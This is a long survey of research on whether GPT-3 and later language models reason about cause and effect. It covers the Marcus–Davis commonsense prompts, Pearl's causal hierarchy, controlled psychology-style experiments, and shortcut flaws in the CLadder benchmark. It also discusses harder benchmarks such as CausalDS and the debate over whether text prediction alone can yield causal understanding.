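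Marcus and Davis acknowledged that they had designed the prompts to be hard for language models. They had also tested prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every one that the game answered reasonably, without recording how many. The list contains near-duplicates and a few prompts with typing errors. Marcus and Davis called the totals "essentially meaningless" and asked researchers not to use the collection as a benchmark. The 45% failure rate therefore cannot be used to estimate how often GPT-3 would fail on ordinary questions.

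### Was the prompt to blame?

Marcus had made a similar argument about GPT-2 in January 2020, in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. When asked to continue a sentence about four plates with one cookie on each, GPT-2 had put the total at 24. Marcus argued that predicting a number at that point is different from working out what has happened. When GPT-3 appeared, users tried his old prompts on it and mostly got better answers. One user had GPT-3 answer as the physicist Stephen Hawking. It correctly counted two cookies on two plates, but then counted eight on three. GPT-3 also wrote the questioner's next line, which corrected the answer to three.

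Users took such episodes as evidence that GPT-3 could do more than its first answer suggested. The blog post *GPT-3* (2020) concluded more generally that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work. The order and format of examples strongly affected GPT-3's accuracy, so there was good reason to take wording seriously. A base model is also not instructed to be correct, and in fiction a sudden death or a sawn-off door is a possible continuation. Summers-Stay compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he does not know.

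Marcus and Davis had anticipated this reply and supplied an example. They introduced the grape juice story by explaining that some actions have serious consequences and others are fine, then offered two answers, "dangerous" and "safe". GPT-3 chose "safe". They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. This is a serious problem for users, who gain little from asking if they must already know the answer to recognise a good prompt. The result is also weak evidence of knowledge, because a random guess would be right half the time and the article doesn't report the same test with bleach, which would have shown whether GPT-3 chose "safe" regardless of the liquid.

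GPT-3's errors can also depend on the sampling settings. A commenter in the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that at temperature 0 a model repeats the same wrong answer every time, even if drawing several answers and ranking them would nearly always produce the right one. In the table prompt, for example, once GPT-3 has written "remove the door", the rest of the story has to deal with a door, no matter how likely "take it apart" was at the start. But the grape juice story went wrong at both settings, so sampling can't fix every case.

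### The same prompts in 2022

In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander retried the published failures on a newer OpenAI model. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the model got five to seven right, depending on how strictly one judges. One clear error involved a simple physical cause. After a water bottle broke and all the water came out, the model's completion left a third of a litre in the bottle. Alexander gave the model 4.5 points on the six failures from the magazine article. He predicted that errors of this kind would keep disappearing within a year or two as models grew.

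In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) responded by rerunning 80 prompts from their collection on the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. The table compares the answers to the six prompts from the magazine.

| Prompt | MIT Technology Review, 2020 | *My Bet*, 2022 | Davis and Marcus, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies | Take a sip to check the taste (right) | Not great, but probably fine (flawed) |
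| Table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Remove the table's legs (right) | Turn the table sideways (right) |
| Lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | Wears the bathing suit to court | Inappropriate, but the court may be lenient (half right) | Inappropriate, but acceptable in very hot weather (wrong) |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's (right) | At the dry cleaner's (right) |
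| Jack already has a top | "He will get a top" | "He will like a bottom" (wrong) | He will make you buy him a top (wrong) |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | The cigarette keeps falling on the floor | The ash makes it more bitter (right) | Ash gets into the lemonade (right) |

Across all 80 prompts, text-davinci-002 had 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate rose from 45% to 50%, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few prompts. But Davis and Marcus did see that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers, stayed on the subject and varied less from run to run. These changes mostly don't show up in a strict count of right and wrong answers.

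Some answers got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log that starts with six, after two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but the newer model answered five. In the story about Barcelona and Tokyo, the newer model answered that the child was born in an airplane. Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander couldn't detect any decline because he retested only failures. Chance adds to this bias, because if a model answers a prompt correctly half the time, rerunning only its failures will make it look better even if it hasn't changed. Two of the apparent improvements are doubtful because GPT-3 had already solved the table and cigarette prompts at other settings in 2020.

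Alexander credited the progress to model size, but nobody outside OpenAI could separate the effect of size from the effect of changes in training, which was also true of the tests with reversed labels. For text-davinci-002, OpenAI had added instruction tuning and started from a base model trained on code as well as text. Either change could have removed the stranger answers.

### Were people correcting the answers by hand?

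In March 2022 the economist Gary Smith concluded that GPT-3's answers were improving because OpenAI's contractors were rewriting the bad ones. OpenAI had disclosed that it employed about 40 contractors to label data. In January Smith had asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and the replies had contradicted one another. One was a question about whether he had a TV. In March he got the same sensible warning twice. Other answers changed overnight. When asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, GPT-3 first replied that it depended on the situation and the next day recommended the match.

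OpenAI denied that it hired people to edit generated answers, and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken. The contractors had produced data for further training, which can improve answers to many questions, including ones nobody on the team had seen. Random sampling explains much of the remaining variation in the answers. When another user asked the campfire question several times in a row, some replies recommended the match and one said either would do. Alexander had also checked for tampering by pairing each GPT-2 prompt with a similar one of his own, and he found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand.

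A published prompt can lose its value as a test even if no one deliberately patches the model. The Marcus and Davis prompts had been on the web since August 2020, along with comments explaining the right answers, and a later model could have learned from those pages. Outsiders could not check whether one did, because OpenAI did not release its training data. New prompts that test the same knowledge avoid this problem.

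### From failures to missing abilities

One absurd answer is enough to refute a claim that a model is reliable, and reliability may be all that matters to a person seeking medical advice. Marcus went further and concluded from the failures that GPT models lack an internal model of the world and that more data would not supply one. Alexander replied in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that people make such errors too. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3, and asked whether she also lacked a model of the world. The comparison involves only one child and a few questions, but it shows a weakness in Marcus's argument, since frequent mistakes could come from a weak or unevenly used ability as well as from having none.

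Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. He gave a 66% probability that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that deep learning models with more parameters and more training examples would avoid the mistakes of earlier ones. He added that even if they did, this would not show that human language works the same way. That dispute is partly about whether text alone can teach a model what words refer to, which a list of right and wrong answers cannot settle.

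Prompts that differ in one causally important detail are more informative, because the answer should change with it. The juice stories come close to this design. In 2020, at temperature 0, all four liquids led to hospital or death. In the 2022 rerun, the model wrote that the drinker tasted the bleach and spat it out, and it described the burns and vomiting that a larger amount would cause. It judged the grape juice probably fine. It also wrote that suntan lotion would have no effect except on someone with an allergy, which Davis and Marcus marked as a failure. With one run per story, these answers are only weak evidence that the newer model was better at telling harmful liquids from harmless ones. Stronger evidence would require many such pairs with the rest of the wording held constant, as in later controlled experiments.

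## What did controlled experiments show about its causal reasoning?

Three studies from 2022 and 2023 tested GPT-3 with sets of questions that differed in one causally important detail, such as which of two events caused the other. The studies used materials that psychologists had designed for people.

### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest is about observation, or what the value of one variable indicates about another. For example, a falling barometer is a good sign of bad weather. The middle level is about intervention, or setting a variable from outside. If someone turns the barometer's needle by hand, the reading no longer indicates anything about the weather. The highest level is about counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case had something been different.

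Pearl writes an intervention as do(X = x). The intervention operates on a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. It sets X to x and deletes every arrow into X, because the usual causes of X no longer determine it.

Suppose that substance A in a wine cask causes both substance B and substance C. Half of all casks contain A. B matches A in 90% of casks, meaning that both are present or both are absent, and C independently does the same. If a taster finds B in a cask, the probability that it contains A rises to 0.9, so the probability of C is

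P(C | B) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Among 20 casks in which the taster finds B, about 16.4 should contain C. Now suppose that the taster adds B to 20 casks by hand. The do-operator deletes the arrow from A to B, and the probability of A stays at 0.5:

P(C | do(B)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Only 10 of these casks should contain C. The result is different in a chain where B causes A and A causes C, with the same 90% match at each step. No arrow points into B, so no arrow needs to be deleted, and adding B leads to the same expected result as finding it. The table gives the expected number of casks with C, out of 20.

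| Causal structure | B found | B added by hand | B found missing | B kept out by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B and C | 16.4 | 10 | 3.6 | 10 |
| B causes A, A causes C | 16.4 | 16.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The two structures give identical numbers for observations in this example, so no amount of passive sampling could tell them apart. Predicting the effect of adding B requires knowing which structure is correct.

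A counterfactual also uses what is known about the individual case. Suppose a cask contains all three substances, and the question is whether it would still contain C if someone had kept B out. If A causes both B and C, it certainly would, because B has no influence on C. For a new cask with unknown contents, keeping B out leaves only a 50% chance of C. In the chain, the answer depends on why the substances sometimes fail to match. If each mismatch comes from a chance event that reverses the normal outcome, no such event occurred in this cask, and without B it would have had neither A nor C. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) describes counterfactuals in general as comparisons between parallel worlds that share the same chance factors.

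### Familiar stories and a reworded one

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) treated GPT-3 as a participant in psychology experiments. They first gave it 12 vignettes, short stories followed by a question, with the temperature set to 0. GPT-3 answered six correctly and, on the other six, made mistakes that people commonly make.

Three of the vignettes tested causal reasoning, and GPT-3 passed all of them. In one, "blickets" are objects that turn on a machine. Object A turned it on and object B did not, and GPT-3 correctly identified A as the blicket. In another, a person with an allergy sneezed at blue flowers but not at red or yellow ones, and GPT-3 correctly removed the blue flowers from a mixed bouquet. In the third, pills A and B can kill and pills C and D cannot. GPT-3 correctly answered four counterfactual questions about them. For example, it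 answered that a man who died after taking pills A and D could still have died without D.

Binz and Schulz then turned the pill problem into a story about a box that makes a sound. Red and green objects set it off, while blue and yellow ones do not. A green and a yellow object together made the box sound, and they asked GPT-3 whether it would have sounded without the yellow one. This question has the same structure as the one about pills A and D, but GPT-3 now answered no. It then answered yes when asked whether a green object alone would make the box sound. When they asked why the green object alone did not work, its reply accepted that it did not. That last question was misleading, so the reply may reflect a tendency to accept a questioner's premise, but this does not explain the contradiction between the first two answers.

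GPT-3 may have done better on the pill problem because its training data contained it or others like it. Binz and Schulz took many of their vignettes from famous experiments, and the pill problem comes from published research on four- and five-year-olds. They rewrote only one causal vignette, which is too few to estimate how often changing the story would cause an error. But their rewordings of other problems also caused errors. In a logic puzzle about four cards, for example, listing the same cards in a different order turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

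### The wine-cask task

To avoid familiar material, Binz and Schulz generated new problems with a program. Their causal task came from an experiment by the psychologists Michael Waldmann and York Hagmayer, who had shown that people distinguish between seeing and doing. The prompt listed 20 wine casks and which of the substances A, B and C each contained. It then stated either that A likely causes both B and C, or that B likely causes A and A likely causes C. GPT-3 had to imagine 20 new casks in which someone had either found or added B, and estimate how many would contain C. Other prompts covered casks without B.

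When A was the common cause, most of GPT-3's answers looked good. Its predictions for interventions matched those of an ideal reasoner, and it correctly expected more casks with C after someone found B. But it did not lower that estimate when B was missing, although the ideal reasoner and human participants did.

GPT-3 gave exactly the same numbers for the chain as for the common cause, although the correct answers differ. It predicted different results for finding B and adding B, which should have been equal in the chain. Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 had not used the causal information and that its correct answers for the common cause were probably accidental.

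GPT-3's failure to use a stated direction of causation doesn't reflect a general inability to use information in a prompt. In another of their tasks, it repeatedly chose between two spaceships, each of which usually flew to its own planet but sometimes went to the other one. If a ship found treasure after going to the other ship's planet, the best choice was to take the other ship next time. GPT-3 did become less likely to repeat its choice in these cases, so it had apparently learned from earlier trips where each ship usually went.

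The wine-cask result depends on one phrasing of the task. In the journal version of the study, Binz and Schulz (2023) added checks that varied the wording of their three other generated tasks, but not of this one. GPT-3's answers were so sensitive to wording elsewhere that a different phrasing might have led it to use the causal structure.

It is also unclear which model they tested. They call it only "Davinci", the most powerful of four GPT-3 models they used through OpenAI's public interface in June 2022. By then OpenAI offered both the original davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, and the name could refer to either. Tidy replies such as "Yes, I think object A is a blicket" are more typical of an instruction-tuned model, though a base model can produce them too. The study is therefore good evidence about a GPT-3 model available in 2022 but weaker evidence about the 2020 base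 model.

### Counterfactual sentences

The grammar of a sentence can also carry causal information. "If cats were vegetarians" implies that cats are not vegetarians, whereas "because the pets are vegetarians" implies that the pets are. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested whether GPT-3 and four smaller language models used this difference. They adapted sentences from psycholinguistic experiments and generated thousands more from templates. For each sentence, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to two endings, such as "fish" and "cabbages". The table gives GPT-3's results on the generated sentences.

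| Context | Sentence to complete | Logical ending | GPT-3 preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Because cats are carnivores … | Families would feed cats with | fish | 97.5% |
| If cats were vegetarians … | Families would feed cats with | cabbages | 71.3% |
| If cats were vegetarians … | In reality, families feed cats with | fish | 72.0% |
| Because the pets are vegetarians … | In fact, people feed the pets with | cabbages | 67.8% |
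| If the pets were vegetarians … | In fact, people feed the pets with | fish | 47.6% |

The second row shows that context could override what GPT-3 had learned about cats. A model could also get this result by raising the probability of "cabbages" whenever "vegetarians" is nearby. The third row tests for that shortcut, because the context still contains "vegetarians" but "in reality" makes "fish" the logical ending. GPT-3 switched endings in many of these sentences. The other models' results barely changed, and GPT-2 rated the counterfactual ending more likely in 53.7% of cases without the phrase and 51.9% with it. On the smaller set of sentences from the psychologists, however, GPT-3's rate fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

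The last two rows are harder because nobody can know what unspecified "pets" eat, so a model has to infer from "if" and "were" that these pets are not vegetarians. With no context sentence, GPT-3 preferred "fish" in 73.8% of cases. After a sentence implying that the pets were not vegetarians, which should have made "fish" more likely, the figure dropped to 47.6%. The word "vegetarians" evidently influenced GPT-3 more than the grammar that negated it. The grammar had some effect, since the figure was only 32.2% after "because". On the psychologists' sentences, GPT-3 got both members of a pair right 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

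Li and colleagues then added a conflicting word to sentences in which neither ending had a strong advantage. Without it, GPT-3 preferred "fish" in 34.8% of cases after "If the pet had loved vegetables" and in 27.3% after "Because the pet loved vegetables". Inserting "rather than meat" after "vegetables", which leaves the logical endings unchanged, raised these figures to 48.5% and 47.0%. Mentioning meat made "fish" more likely whether or not it made sense, and nearly eliminated the difference between "if" and "because". When the researchers moved the mention of meat to the start of the sentence, using "instead of meat", GPT-3 preferred "fish" less often after "if" (28.5%) than after "because" (33.8%).

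GPT-3 was sensitive to grammatical signs of a counterfactual, though associated words could easily outweigh them. Changing "people feed the pet" to "people would feed the pet" keeps the sentence inside the imagined world, where "cabbages" is the logical ending. With this change, GPT-3's preference for "fish" fell from 34.8% to 14.0%. These tests measure how a model interprets counterfactual language, which is only part of working out what would have happened.

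Here too the model's identity is uncertain. Li and colleagues name text-davinci-003 and say they ran their experiments from April to August 2022, but OpenAI did not release that model until November. Either the name or the dates must be wrong. In any case, the model was probably a successor of the original GPT-3.

### What makes something a mop?

People's understanding of ordinary words may include causal knowledge. According to a psychological theory called HIPE, people judge an object such as a mop by four factors: what it was made for, its physical structure, the user's goal, and what the user does with it. The theory places structure and action closest to the outcome. So once a listener knows that an object is a bundle of thick cloth on a stick and that someone pressed the cloth against a puddle, it should matter little whether anyone designed it as a mop.

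Musker and Pavlick (2023), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, gave both models stories from an experiment that had confirmed this pattern in people. In the basic mop story, Jane makes the object to clean up spills, and John later uses it on a wet kitchen floor. Each variant changes one factor. For example, a bundle of plastic bags replaces the cloth, the object comes together by accident while Jane is clearing the attic, or John presses the bare end of the stick against the water. The models judged whether John had probably wiped up the spill, whether the story illustrated the function of a mop, and whether "mop" was an appropriate name. Other stories involved a pencil and a whistle.

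The GPT-3 model was text-davinci-002, which had already been trained on code and instructions. When it answered yes or no, its judgements had a rank correlation of 0.81 with people's, where 1 means an identical order. But it matched only four of the theory's six predictions about which factor should matter more, and guessing would match three on average. With a seven-point rating scale like the one people had used, it matched three and the correlation fell to 0.67. Musker and Pavlick tried five other ways of presenting the stories to GPT-3, and all gave lower correlations. GPT-4 reached 0.88 with yes-or-no answers and 0.92 with the rating scale, and it reproduced the main patterns in the human data.

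GPT-3 correctly answered 13 of 15 direct questions about the three objects, including whether a mop made of unabsorbent material would work, but it did not give such facts the right weight when a story contained several of them. The comparison is limited because it covers only three objects and one of the whistle stories was flawed. In that story, John whispers his dog's name into the object instead of blowing into it, which is supposed to be ineffective but could well bring the dog. The stories also came from a paper published in 2004, so they might have been in GPT-4's training data. Musker and Pavlick warned against taking GPT-4's success as proof that it processes such concepts as people do.

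### Benchmarks after GPT-3

In 2023 researchers started to build larger tests, and the results depended on how much a model could recall. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, covered causal discovery, counterfactuals and the causes of particular events. GPT-4 did well on many of these tasks, but in some of them the variables had meaningful names. A model trained on text saying that altitude affects temperature could identify the cause without further reasoning. Corr2Cause, a benchmark by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, removed this help by using unnamed variables. Models had to judge whether a causal claim followed from a list of correlations, and existing language models scored close to chance.

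Jin and colleagues also created CLadder, which became a standard test. Its yes-or-no questions, about 10,000 in all, cover all three of Pearl's levels, and a program generates them from causal graphs and probabilities. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) calls it a closed test because each question supplies the causal graph and all the numbers needed to answer it. Even the best models of 2023 made systematic errors about interventions and counterfactuals, and the GPT-3 models in the original study scored only slightly above chance.

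Current reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, regularly score over 90% on CLadder. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) showed that these scores are weaker evidence of causal reasoning than they seem. They generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and looked for patterns that would give away the answers. Many questions state the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, then ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two numbers in the question nearly always gives the correct answer, even though this uses observations to answer a question about an intervention. In the wine example with A as the common cause, the same comparison would wrongly imply that adding B produces C.

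A random forest, a simple statistical classifier with no ability to reason, learned such patterns and answered 87% of the questions correctly. Small language models that initially scored 52% to 64% all scored above 94% after training on 16,000 examples. Many current models may have been trained on similar questions, because copies of CLadder are widespread online. Clarke and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked.

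The researchers also deleted the background conditions and the causal graph from the questions, which in principle makes them unsolvable, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities instead, accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above that. These results show that CLadder does not require the reasoning it is supposed to test, but they do not prove that the models would ignore a causal graph that mattered. A model can guess the usual structure when the graph is missing, and the guess will often be right because the questions are built from templates.

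High scores on CLadder also did not carry over to CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. The leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on it, about the same as guessing. The random forest scored 79.1%, so the language models were apparently not using the same patterns as it was, and learned shortcuts are an incomplete explanation. Further training on causal problems might help. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model trained this way also did well on four other causal benchmarks, though one of them was CLadder, where high scores are hard to interpret.

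### Current models on harder problems

CausalDS, the benchmark by Leban and colleagues, is a better test of current models because its questions are harder to answer from memory or by a shortcut. A program creates a new causal graph, generates data from it and has a language model write a story that fits. The model being tested receives the story and data and can write and run code, but has no internet access. It may have to identify causal relations, estimate the effect of an intervention or answer a counterfactual question. Some questions have no answer that the graph and data could justify, and the model should decline to answer those.

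One story concerns farmers who receive a subsidy for irrigation. Irrigation increases soil erosion, but how easily water passes through the soil, which nobody has measured, affects both the decision to irrigate and the amount of erosion. A simple comparison of irrigated and unirrigated fields would therefore mix the effect of irrigation with the effect of the soil. The subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, so statisticians would call it an instrument. An instrument can help estimate an effect, but usually only with assumptions beyond those in the causal graph.

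Leban and colleagues tested 12 models three times on each of two exams, one with 100 tasks modelled on real data sets and a harder one with 200 tasks. The table shows the average share of correct answers on questions with a definite right or wrong answer, including those that a model should decline to answer.

| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
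| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

The realistic exam has only about 35 such questions, so each is worth nearly three points. Claude Fable 5.1 also lost points there because safety filters blocked some of its answers. The hard exam excludes stories that triggered these filters.

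None of the 12 models repeated GPT-3's basic failure in the wine-cask task, which was to ignore a stated causal structure. All of them, including the small ones, recovered the causal graph almost perfectly from stories that were longer and less explicit than the two sentences GPT-3 received. GPT-6 Astra also usually identified which questions the available information could answer. When the researchers repeated a set of tasks ten times, its success on questions with a definite right or wrong answer hardly changed, but its numerical estimates and ranges varied much more.

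Most other models now have the most difficulty judging whether an effect can be determined at all. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that it could when the graph did not allow it, usually because the story contained an instrument like the subsidy. Some models answered nearly every solvable question correctly but declined only about half of the unsolvable ones. All 12 models were also overconfident about numbers, giving 95% ranges that contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the range was centred on the correct estimate but too narrow.

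GPT-5.2, now several versions old, was still sensitive to irrelevant wording. Clarke and colleagues removed one token at a time from CLadder questions and ran each version 100 times. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost never after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question with different variable names correctly only 8% of the time, but deleting any one of several unimportant tokens raised that to almost 100%.

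## Can a model learn cause and effect only by predicting text?

Some researchers took GPT-3's causal errors as a sign of a limit that no larger model could overcome, because a model trained only to predict text never acts on the world. Others replied that text describes many actions and their results. The dispute mixes three claims that need different evidence: that GPT-3 lacked causal understanding, that next-token prediction cannot produce such understanding in any model, and that prediction can produce it, but not reliably.

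### The argument from observational data

The case for impossibility has three premises:

1. Next-token training rewards a model only for matching the distribution of its training text.
2. That text is a passive record of observations.
3. Observations alone do not determine what an intervention would do.

If all three are true, a language model cannot learn the effects of interventions, even with more data or parameters. Judea Pearl drew this conclusion for machine learning in general. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes his statement that a system which only optimises some property of observed data stays at the lowest level of his hierarchy, whatever its objective function.

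The third premise is a mathematical result, the causal hierarchy theorem. The wine cask example used three substances to illustrate it, but two variables are enough. Suppose A and B are each present in half of all cases, and are either both present or both absent in 80% of all cases.

| Causal structure | Chance of B when A is found | Chance of B when someone adds A |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 80% | 80% |
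| B causes A | 80% | 50% |
| A hidden factor causes both | 80% | 50% |

A model trained on written records of these cases would minimise its loss by giving B a probability of 80% after A, whichever structure is correct. Its average loss on that prediction would be 0.50 in all three worlds, so training could not distinguish between them. Listing B before A in the records would not help, because the probabilities are the same in both directions. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) similarly suggests that language models may need more than a symmetric prediction objective to capture real causal and temporal asymmetries.

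Extra assumptions can sometimes show which causal explanation is right when more than one fits the data. One statistical method assumes linear effects and random variation that does not follow a bell curve, and it can infer from measurements alone that altitude affects temperature. The order of events in time also helps, but *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) acknowledges that recovering causes from time-ordered data still requires assumptions about structure. Data from an intervention is the most reliable evidence. If someone makes A present in 90% of new cases, a rise in the share with B from 50% to 74% means that A causes B, while a share that stays at 50% means that it does not.

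### The octopus and the stochastic parrot

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about meaning in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), published the year GPT-3 appeared. They defined meaning as the relation between a linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, because the speaker's intention concerns something outside language.

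In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies, although it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. The octopus handles small talk well, and when the other person sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when she is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help her. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

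Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This matters for causal learning too, because a unit test is a written record of an action and its result. The thought experiment cannot show whether a model needs special equipment to use such records, so that has to be tested empirically.

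The octopus cannot pick out a coconut among other objects, and it cannot work out what a stick would do to a bear. A model could be unable to identify objects and still reason correctly about causes described in words. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained on form alone. They accepted that photographs or records of successful conversations might supply some meaning, so the abilities of a current model that also learned from images or human feedback would not refute their claim.

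*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) applied this view to models such as GPT-3. It described a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". The paper argued that the system's text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the reader's mind or any model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine cannot do so. This reason supports the claim about communication better than the claim about the world, since a system could represent how things work without intending to tell anyone.

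### Repeating causal facts

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why language models answer some causal questions correctly. They found a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem, which applies only when a learner has no causal assumptions. Text can state such assumptions directly. For example, a Wikipedia article may explain that altitude affects temperature.

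Zečević and colleagues give the example of the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which wealth could explain. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A country has high chocolate consumption exactly when it is rich and a coin lands heads, and it has many laureates exactly when it is rich and a second coin lands heads. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but half of those with high chocolate consumption do. Forcing a country to eat more chocolate leaves its chance of having many laureates at a quarter. A model can give that answer if its training text includes the statement that wealth causes both and chocolate does not cause laureates. Zečević and colleagues call the process that generates such statements a meta causal model, because its variables are facts about another causal model.

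"Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal" (2023) conjectures that language models give correct causal answers only when the training text contained the relevant fact and repeating it minimised the training error. It calls such models "causal parrots". This would explain uneven performance, since text also contains false causal statements and omits many true ones. The paper acknowledges that it does not prove the conjecture. A proof would require identifying the processes that put causal facts into the training data and showing that the correct answers minimised the training error, which the paper describes as close to infeasible. Its experiments therefore measure only how often models answer correctly.

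GPT-3 gave acceptable answers to 61% of 36 questions about everyday physics. It correctly answered 45% of 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. Always answering yes would have scored 75%. GPT-3 got none of six questions right when the chains used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4 got all six right, as well as all 20 questions about ordinary chains. The paper lists its GPT-3 model as text-similarity-davinci-001, a name OpenAI used for a model that compares texts, so it is unclear which model wrote the answers.

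GPT-4's success is hard to explain as repetition of particular facts, because ordinary text doesn't describe what a Quab causes. But an early version of the study was online before GPT-4 was trained, and the model might have learned from it. A defender of the conjecture could also reply that GPT-4 learned the general rule for causal chains from text. Applying a general rule to new cases is a large part of what people mean by reasoning, though, so a defender who makes this reply concedes much of the contrast between reasoning and parroting.

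### Learning to experiment by imitation

The premise that text is purely observational is the easiest to challenge. A report that someone added A to 100 casks and then found B in 80 describes an intervention, and it would settle the two-variable example. As Lampinen and colleagues pointed out, experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. Web text contains many similar accounts, including descriptions of debugging in which a programmer changes something, sees the result and explains it.

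One experiment tested whether an agent could learn to find causes purely by imitation. Each episode had five variables, A to E, connected by a new random causal graph. A programmed expert set each variable in turn, recorded the effects, and then chose the intervention that would raise a target variable most. The agent learned to predict the expert's actions, much as a language model learns to predict tokens. In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause.

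In the hardest test, the agent had to choose its own interventions, and D was the best variable to change to raise E. The agent earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the optimal strategy more closely than they matched simple rules or strategies based on correlation. It discovered and used a causal link that had never occurred in its training data, which counts against a general claim that passive learners can only repeat the causal links in theirs.

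The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next token. In a text-based game, colour, shape or texture secretly determined which object earned a reward. Chinchilla could change an object's features and see whether the object earned the reward, then had to choose among new objects. The prompt contained four solved episodes, in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. Chinchilla could still succeed when the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had selected examples that worked well for the first two properties, so Chinchilla would probably have done worse with an ordinary prompt.

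These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The training data contained interventions, and the agent had to intervene again to learn about each new graph because observing was not enough. It had learned how to discover causes, which is different from already knowing them. The graphs were also small and had no feedback loops, and the agent was trained on a practically unlimited supply of expert demonstrations. Lampinen and colleagues expected active training to produce more robust causal strategies than passive training.

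### A board inside the network

Researchers have used the board game Othello to test whether learning to predict a sequence can produce an internal model of the process that generates it. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on the moves of 20 million random legal games. Each move was a single token naming a square, and the model was given no rules or picture of the board.

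On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers excluded all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misclassified 26%.

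A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers altered the network's internal activity so that the probe's output showed a disc of the other colour, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The average number of errors per position fell from 2.68 without the alteration to 0.12 with it. On boards that cannot arise in a legal game, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network was evidently using an internal board to choose its moves, even on positions far from its training data.

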